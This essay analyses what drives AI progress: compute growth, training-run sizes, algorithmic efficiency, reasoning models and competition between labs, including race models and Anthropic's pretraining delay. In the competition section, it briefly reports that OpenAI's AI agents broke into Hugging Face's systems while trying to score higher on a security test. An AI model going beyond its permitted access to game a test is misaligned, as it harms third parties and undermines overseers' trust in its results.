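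The leading companies' computing power has grown even faster than the total supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about a 17-fold increase in two years. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

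If a company's compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold, the company's share increases by about half each year. This can continue for a while, because most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Once those developers hold most of the stock, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Speeding up production would then be hard, since the world already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

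Individual sites are growing as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for a single data centre doubles every seven months in computing power and every ten months in electrical power. The difference implies that the best sites get about 40% more computation per watt each year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

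Electricity and money could both slow the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projected from data up to 2025 that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. At the more recent ten-month doubling time, the largest system would pass 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing, savings or new investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

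AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving users in 2024, but divided it about evenly between the two in 2025. If that shift continues, the company's training compute will grow more slowly than its stock of chips.

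### The size of recent training runs

The scaling account depends on how much compute goes into each model, and the evidence on this is poor. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run grew much more slowly than 4.3-fold a year. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces other Epoch AI estimates, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ and GPT-5 at only 6 × 10²⁵. The record therefore grew 2.4-fold in 19 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) likewise guessed that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially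 more compute than GPT-4.5, but they called their uncertainty extremely wide.

If these figures are even roughly right, the third premise was false for more than a year. The best ECI scores kept rising at their faster pace throughout that period, which the size of the largest training runs can't easily explain.

The compute estimates could still be badly wrong, and about half of the notable models have none, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch AI marks many of its estimates as low-precision, and it imputed the figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. An estimate made that way can't be evidence that compute determines benchmark scores, because it assumes that relationship.

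Even with full disclosure, people would disagree about what to count. Compute figures usually cover the final training run but not the experiments before it. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller model's total.

### Steady progress, slowdowns and overhangs

The scaling account predicts smooth progress by default. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and the scaling exponent is 0.05, the reducible loss falls by about 7% every year. In the formula, progress does not speed up further progress, so compounding acceleration would need another cause.

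Progress would slow if money, power or chips ran short. If growth in training compute dropped from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the reducible loss would fall by about 4.5% a year instead of 7%, unless better methods made up the difference.

The account also allows a jump when a company releases an overhang. An overhang is an input or improvement that has built up unused and can be put to use all at once. Consider a company whose computing power grows fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If the company gives a constant share of its chips to its largest training run, that run also grows fourfold a year. Now suppose it keeps the run at the same size for two years while its stock of chips keeps growing, and then goes back to the old share. The reducible loss, starting from 100, would change as follows:

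| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady scaling | 100 | 93 | 87 | 81 |
| Pause, then scaling resumes in year 2 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 81 |

In year 2, the company's largest run becomes 16 times as large, and the reducible loss drops by 13% at once. This drop brings the company to where steady scaling would have put it, though it would look like a jump to someone who had followed only the company's recent models. In year 3, the old rate resumes.

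The chips in a compute overhang are rarely idle. Companies use them for experiments and for serving customers, so moving them to one large training run leaves less computing power for that work. The company also needs enough good data and has to keep a much larger system working. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one was large enough, and members of the team later said that data had become a tighter limit than computing power for parts of the work.

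In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that training compute could start growing rapidly again, because companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction, at more than twice GPT-4.5's compute and about 15 times GPT-5's.

In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 partly to more computing power. The commenter suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the research and compute that had built up in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation against which others should be judged, and does not claim to have proved it. GPT-4.5 complicates this account because OpenAI completed that much larger pretraining run during those two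 years, though it did not build GPT-5 at that scale.

RL offered a different kind of overhang, because when it used only 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company could multiply that compute many times without adding much to its total bill. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up RL tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would catch up with pretraining in eight months and could then grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year. Yet in November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The best scores do not yet show a slowdown from the end of cheap RL growth.

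OpenAI may still have some overhang. Half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at the efficiency assumed above for GPT-4.5. That is roughly three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Using all of those chips for one model would mean stopping every other experiment for more than three months.

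## Better algorithms as a driver

The largest training runs grew slowly between early 2025 and September 2026, yet the best models kept improving quickly. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate to explain this. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually include new network designs and training procedures in this, and often better training data.

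If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by the same proportion every year, and developers use the saved compute to train stronger models, capability keeps rising even when training runs stop growing. Methods have clearly improved, but it is much less clear how fast they have improved and how much of the improvement would have happened without more compute.

### Splitting a year's gain

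With *C* for training compute and *G* for the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, effective compute is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = G \times C, \quad\text{so}\quad \log C_{\text{eff}} = \log G + \log C$$

Taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum, so we can calculate each factor's share of the growth. Suppose training compute grows 4.3-fold in a year, its average pace since 2010, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12.9-fold, or 3.7 doublings. Compute accounts for 2.1 of those doublings and algorithms for 1.6, or 43%. If efficiency rises sixfold instead, the algorithms' share is 55%.

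The share of progress due to better algorithms also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grew 1.7-fold a year, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would account for 77% of the growth in effective compute, even if researchers were finding new methods no faster than before.

To measure *G*, a developer estimates how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model, then divides that by the compute the new model used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The scaling curve for the 2025 methods implies that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the year's gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

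### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The standard historical figure is about threefold a year. For their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more valuable over time:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of $e^{a+b}$ each year. If one parameter is as useful as 1.6 parameters were a year earlier, and one token is as useful as 1.8 tokens were, then a given amount of compute is as useful as 2.9 times that amount was. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss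 had halved about every eight months. They also tried dozens of other versions of the formula, which gave a wide range of estimates. Their analysis leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year by comparing training compute with capability on their common benchmark scale. They describe this result as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. One would expect a higher figure because benchmark scores reflect later training as well as pretraining.

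The largest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly later developers can reproduce an existing capability. For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis keeps only the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute over time. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights each level by the author's own judgment gives about 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

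Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A later developer knows that the capability is achievable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. So a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model doesn't mean that this year's best model used its compute 20 times as efficiently. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the questions. Newer models often use more compute per answer too, which isn't counted in a comparison of training compute.

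The estimates also differ in how much they credit to data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic" is a misleading name for everything left over after compute, because much of it is better data. Millidge argues from experience and offers little detailed evidence, but a small modern model gives some idea of the possible size. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

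| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. Excluding the savings from cheaper hardware, the rest is about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the historical estimate, but nanochat is tiny by current standards, and some methods help large models much more than small ones.

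### Why the split is hard to identify

Compute and methods improved together, so the historical record contains few cases of old methods at large scale or new methods at small scale. To separate the contributions of compute and algorithms, an analyst has to assume how much compute would have achieved alone, and the estimate is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the reducible loss falls by 14% in a year in which compute grows 4.3-fold. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, compute would have had to grow about 20-fold to produce that fall without better algorithms, so algorithms contributed a factor of 4.7. If the exponent is 0.07, compute would have had to grow 8.6-fold, so algorithms contributed a factor of 2.

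Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind that gain. They trained small models with and without the most important innovations of those years and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. Together, these explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, which leaves at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

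Much of the gap closed when they trained models of different sizes. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with compute. The most important case is the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A small difference in scaling exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small amount of compute, and let *C* be compute as a multiple of that amount. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$ with the old method and $C^{-0.06}$ with the new one, the old method needs $C^{1.2}$ to match the new one, so

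$$G = \frac{C^{1.2}}{C} = C^{0.2}$$

The new method is 4 times as efficient when *C* is a thousand and 16 times as efficient when *C* is a million. As compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the method's measured advantage rises by 34% a year, even with no new inventions.

Other methods help about equally at every size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites layer normalisation as an example, which keeps the numbers passing through a network within a stable range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested are of this kind and brought small gains. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research, attributes most of the decade's gain in pretraining efficiency to scale-dependent methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead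 author of the 2024 estimate, largely accepts the finding.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by the same group, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed, which is less than half of the threefold estimate on a log scale. A company that keeps scaling will also keep getting the gains that depend on scale. Those gains would mostly stop growing if compute did, so a forecast that assumes efficiency keeps tripling each year while compute stalls is probably too optimistic.

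In Davidson's example, a company could correct for this by training a model with 2026 methods on only 2025's compute, 10²⁵ operations, and finding how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain at constant compute would be a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 by the usual calculation. Davidson thinks the correction is small when companies measure progress every few months, because compute has less time to grow between measurements. Companies have the data to check this but have not published it.

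Analysts can also count the same improvement twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were improving results about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives reasons to doubt that such a rate can have lasted long. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the larger system reaches only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider who assumed the new chips ran at 60% has already counted that gain as computing power. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical speed. However, Amodei can see results that outsiders cannot, and the article's author has never trained a language model.

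### Kaplan's evidence from late 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, the strongest such statement yet from inside a leading company. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4.5, and many used considerably less.

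According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes RL. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and he guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the limit. If he is right, Opus 4.6, which came a year after GPT-4.5, scored 17 points higher on the public ECI with at most about a quarter of the training compute.

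That is hard to explain without better methods. But training compute includes only the computation used to train one model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and producing training data use so much of it. A company with few chips would find fewer improvements to its methods. Crediting algorithms with all the progress that the final training run doesn't explain therefore understates compute's contribution.

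Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the losses can be compared only within a company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

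The pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. On the public index, GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. Almost all of this gain must have come from training the models to reason and letting them reason at length, rather than from better pretraining.

### Reasoning models

Researchers already knew that language models do better on hard problems when they work through them step by step. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first major models trained to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the final answer, but over many problems the models learn to break a task into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach. This training also makes extra computation when answering much more useful, because the models have learned how to use it.

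Reasoning models' ECI scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. We can't tell from this how much of the difference is due to reasoning, because the two rates cover different periods. The series for other models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so we can't know how fast their scores would have risen after that.

Pairs of closely related models are better evidence. In Epoch AI's scores, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 133.1 in December 2024 with its V3 model, and 139.7 less than a month later with R1, a reasoning model it built on the same pretrained network. The 6.6-point difference is about a year's progress at the older rate. In July 2025, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 144.8 and the ordinary version scored 139.0.

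Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. The factor is probably smaller for most other work, because questions of this kind reward careful reasoning and have answers that a computer can check.

The timing fits only roughly, since the best ECI score began rising faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. But there are few models at the frontier, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the date could easily be off by five months. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 speed-up to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps the two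 companies adopted the same method at different times, though Anthropic's later speed-up has other possible explanations.

Researchers also dispute how much of the gain is algorithmic. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the developer or the customer pays for them. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that about half of the benefit comes from the training and half from the longer reasoning. The training improves answers even when the model does not reason at length. If companies got most of their gains by spending more on each answer, progress would slow once the answers became too expensive.

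The discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes checking whether costs per task are doubling faster than time horizons. Suppose one model costs $1 to run on a one-hour task, and its successor can do four-hour tasks. If the successor costs $4 per task, replacing an hour of human work still costs $1, and the total is higher only because the tasks are longer. If it costs $40, replacing an hour of human work costs ten times as much as before, and developers could not repeat such increases many times before people became cheaper. Redwood Research thinks most of the recent progress did not come from such increases.

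Ivanov found that about half of the progress of open models came without any improvement in loss. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the finding combines the effects of better training and longer answers. The Qwen pair has the same problem. A clean test would compare models with the same pretrained network and the same budget per answer that differ only in their later training.

### Small steps and large ideas

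A steady rate of algorithmic progress can come from many small improvements or a few large ones. Amodei describes both: companies often find changes worth a factor of about 1.2 in compute, sometimes 2, and every once in a while 10. Suppose improvements arrive at random and average sixfold a year. The table shows what would happen if they were all the same size:

| Gain from each improvement | Average number a year | Progress from each one, at the average rate | Chance of a year with none |
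|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 9.8 | 1.2 months | under 0.01% |
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 4.6 months | 8% |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 15 months | 46% |

Algorithmic progress is similar from year to year when it comes from small improvements, but when it comes from ideas that each bring a tenfold gain, almost half of all years have no progress and a single discovery can bring more than an average year's progress. The long-run average is the same in both cases, so a ten-year average doesn't show whether jumps are likely.

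The history of pretraining is closer to the last row than the smooth trend lines suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. The largest of these gains, two- to threefold, probably came from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. But the transformer did not bring its full benefit at once, because much of it appeared only as developers trained larger models.

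Researchers also tend to find scale-dependent improvements at about the time they begin to matter. DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data made little difference to small models, and discovering it required expensive experiments. It came soon after training runs had become large enough for the mistake to waste a lot of compute. If researchers had overlooked the mistake for another five years, correcting it would have brought a much larger gain all at once.

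Reasoning models came closer to a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 ECI points above the best earlier model, about a year's gain at the old rate, although the 90% interval for its score runs from 133 to 138. Progress then continued faster than before, because developers could keep adding RL compute and training problems and lengthening the models' reasoning.

Two ideas in less than a decade are too few to estimate how often such changes occur. But they show that a large discovery does not always produce an equally large jump, because its benefits may take years of scaling to appear. A jump is most likely when a new method works immediately at the scale companies already use. o1 met that condition because it had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

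## Competition between companies and countries as a driver

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was short. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. Chips and research both cost money, and rivalry of this kind would explain why developers spend so much on them. The argument has three premises:

1. A company or country that falls behind in AI loses something it values, such as customers, investors or military security.
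2. Each of them therefore does more to stay ahead than it would if it had no rivals.
3. This extra effort makes models more capable.

Many insiders accept the second premise. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But whether the extra effort makes models more capable depends on the form it takes. Competitive pressure, meaning the difference that rivals make to a developer's choices, can have three effects that people often run together:

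- Developers invest more in chips, researchers and experiments. This clearly raises capability.
- Developers release models earlier. This changes what the public can use, but the company already had the model. Any effect on later models is indirect, through revenue and what the company learns from users.
- Developers take less care, for example by testing less or spending less on security. This may save time, but it can also cost time. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a security test, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

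### Patent races

Economists have studied the link between rivalry and investment since long before the AI boom. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled firms racing to make one discovery. The first to succeed wins a prize worth *V*, and the others get nothing. A firm that invests *x* makes the discovery at a rate of *h*(*x*) per year, and its rivals have a combined rate of *H*. With an interest rate of ρ, the firm's expected profit is

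$$\frac{V\,h(x)}{\rho + h(x) + H} - x$$

Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed this one assumption in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*. Their firms pay *x* every year until someone wins, so, leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, the expected profit becomes

$$\frac{V\,h(x) - x}{\rho + h(x) + H}$$

The change reverses the effect of rivals on each firm's spending. Suppose the prize is worth $2 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm's yearly rate of discovery is the square root of its spending in billions:

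| Firms in the race | Loury: each firm's one-off spending | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm's yearly spending | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.25 billion | 12 months | $0.48 billion | 8.6 months |
| 4 | $0.18 billion | 7.1 months | $0.74 billion | 3.5 months |
| 8 | $0.11 billion | 4.6 months | $0.87 billion | 1.6 months |

When firms pay for research at the start, each extra rival lowers a firm's chance of recovering its money, so each firm spends less. When they pay by the year, extra rivals end the race sooner, so a firm that speeds up sustains the higher spending for less time, which gives each firm a reason to spend more. In both models, the discovery comes sooner with more firms.

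AI companies pay in both ways. Salaries and short rentals of chips are like Lee and Wilde's yearly payments, while data centres and long contracts are closer to Loury's payment at the start. These commitments can reach hundreds of billions of dollars for a single company. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes the figure in the title from the company's filing for its stock market listing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

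The single prize in Loury's race fits AI much less well, because companies sell one model after another, and a company whose model is second best can still earn billions. But some companies expect a larger prize at the end. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the first company to do that left the others far behind, the race would look more like Loury's.

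Both models also assume that firms can buy as much research as they want at a fixed price. But AI companies compete for the same chips and researchers, so part of any extra spending only raises prices. They still have some room to outbid everyone else, since OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

### The inverted U

More competition can also weaken the incentive to innovate, because it reduces what the winner earns. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared British companies' profit margins with their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

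Their explanation depends on how close the firms are. In an industry with two firms, for example, a firm one step ahead might earn 10 while the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms might earn 4 each if competition is mild and 1 each if it is fierce. Fierce competition then raises the reward for pulling ahead from 6 to 9, but cuts the reward for catching up from 4 to 1. When competition is mild, firms are level most of the time, so a little more competition increases innovation. When it is already fierce, one firm is ahead most of the time and the follower is discouraged, so more competition reduces innovation.

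The leading American AI companies look like the level firms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. On this theory, rivalry among them should raise investment.

The theory would predict less effort from Chinese developers, who are further behind and earn much less. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They have nevertheless kept trying to catch up, perhaps because copying is cheap, or because investors and governments value a national AI industry for reasons other than its current profits. Profit margins are also a poor measure of competition in AI, because a company that spends investors' money in the hope of later profits has low margins even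 if it has few rivals.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models how competition can lead AI teams to take less care. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

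A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

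$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, adding a third team can make disaster slightly less likely, because the winner tends to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win. At *e* = 0.1, the reduction is about two percentage points.

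The model predicts that competition makes the winner less safe, but it doesn't predict how quickly capability improves. It assigns each team's capability at random at the start, and no team can raise it by investing, so competition doesn't make the AI more capable.

It is also too strong to assume that safety always makes a team lose its position. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that rivals then copy them to compete for the same candidates. He calls this a race to the top, though he accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real and that a company in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy induces other companies to race for capability as well as for safety. They disagree about which of these responses is stronger,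 and the recruitment stories in Amodei's essay can't settle that.

### How companies reacted to R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. Many investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at less than $6 million, though this excluded earlier research and experiments.

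The large technology companies didn't cut their spending after R1 came out. In early February 2025, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending plans for the year of about $75 billion and $100 billion, well above what they had spent in 2024. These plans were probably well under way before the release, so they show only that a cheap rival did not lead the companies to spend less.

Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which was the clearest public response to R1. The best-known release that followed, o3-mini, came out on 31 January and was available for free, but OpenAI had announced it in December and had already planned to launch it around the end of January. Evidence that R1 caused anyone to invest more is much harder to find.

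### How followers catch up

On the public ECI, R1 scored only three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Followers are still fairly close to the leaders. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models.

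Followers can save money because most research spending goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of three companies' final training runs with everything they spent on compute for research and development:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
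|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A follower can skip many experiments if it knows which ones succeeded, so it should be able to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax, a Chinese company, fits this prediction, but the share at Z.ai, which is also Chinese, is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax result also depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the company's share falls to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research on video.

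Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the leading developers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A follower can learn from such exchanges how a stronger model solves a problem, which is more useful than knowing that a solution exists. But a follower that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it would tend to slow down when the leaders do.

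Fast copying speeds up progress by helping weaker companies improve and forcing the leader to keep moving. But it also gives the leader less time to earn back the cost of an expensive discovery, which weakens the incentive to make one. Patent-race models leave this out because they assume the winner gets the whole prize.

### Dividing compute between research and customers

Competing AI companies have to split their chips between research, which improves the next model, and serving customers, which brings in money now and keeps them from leaving for a rival. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic still favoured research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research that year, or about 60% of the combined total, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

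At that time, investors had to cover much of the cost, because Anthropic's total compute bill of $6.8 billion was about one and a half times its revenue. A year later, customers were paying for the company's growth instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so the expense was only 55% of revenue. The two compute figures may not include exactly the same costs, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

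### Anthropic's six-week delay

Competitive pressure does not always stop a leading company from slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He called the delay very substantial given how close the race is. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

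The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic can still test new methods, run RL on existing models and add chips. The model it starts training in January can use everything its researchers learn in the meantime, so it should be better than the one they would have started in November. The company's main permanent loss is the help that the November model would have given its researchers.

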